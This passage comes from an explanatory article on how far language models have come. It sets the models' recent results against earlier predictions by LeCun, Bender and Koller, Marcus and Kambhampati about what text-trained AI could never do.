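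The strongest models therefore meet some standards for human-level intelligence and fail others. They usually score well above a competent person on written tests of knowledge and reasoning. They can learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as people but can't retain what they learned the way people do. They are still not reliable enough to do most professional jobs without supervision, though the Epoch AI results suggest that this could change quickly for work that mostly involves documents and data.

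### What critics said models would never do

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model could not learn, for example, that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never know it. OpenAI's models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year, so he was wrong either about what text contains or about what a model can infer from it.

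Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that learns English only by listening in on two people's messages. When a bear attacks one of them, who asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave the question to GPT-2, which produced nonsense. Current models give sensible advice, so the practical part of the prediction failed. Their main claim was that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Good advice doesn't settle that, and the claim is no longer easy to test because leading models also learn from images.

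Marcus was more careful to say what would prove him wrong. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that by 2029 AI would not be able to do at least three of five things:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- do the same for a novel
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a non-expert's instructions
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check

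The last of these predictions now looks wrong. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the Lean version of its model's proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, which takes up 1,147 pages in ordinary writing. His prediction about code is at least in serious doubt. No robot can yet cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, and his other predictions run until 2029. Sutton's complaint that language models don't keep learning from their own experience also still applies to the models people use.

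The prediction about planning is the hardest to judge. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in early 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves. His group tested them on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in the right order, and on a disguised version that replaces the usual words with misleading ones. The best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the plain puzzles, and none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Later that year, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones.

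Kambhampati's claim would have been wrong within months as a forecast of what AI companies would achieve, but he was writing about models trained mainly to predict text. His group treated o1 as a different kind of system because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason. For nearly all the successes of 2026, it is similarly unclear how much came from more compute, because the models also had new training methods and tools such as Lean. The successes disprove the claim that computers could never do these things, but they don't show whether a much larger GPT-4 could have done them.

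GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a test of that. Repeating it at fifty times GPT-4's compute would take about as much computing as GPT-6 Astra did, and would probably result in a worse product.
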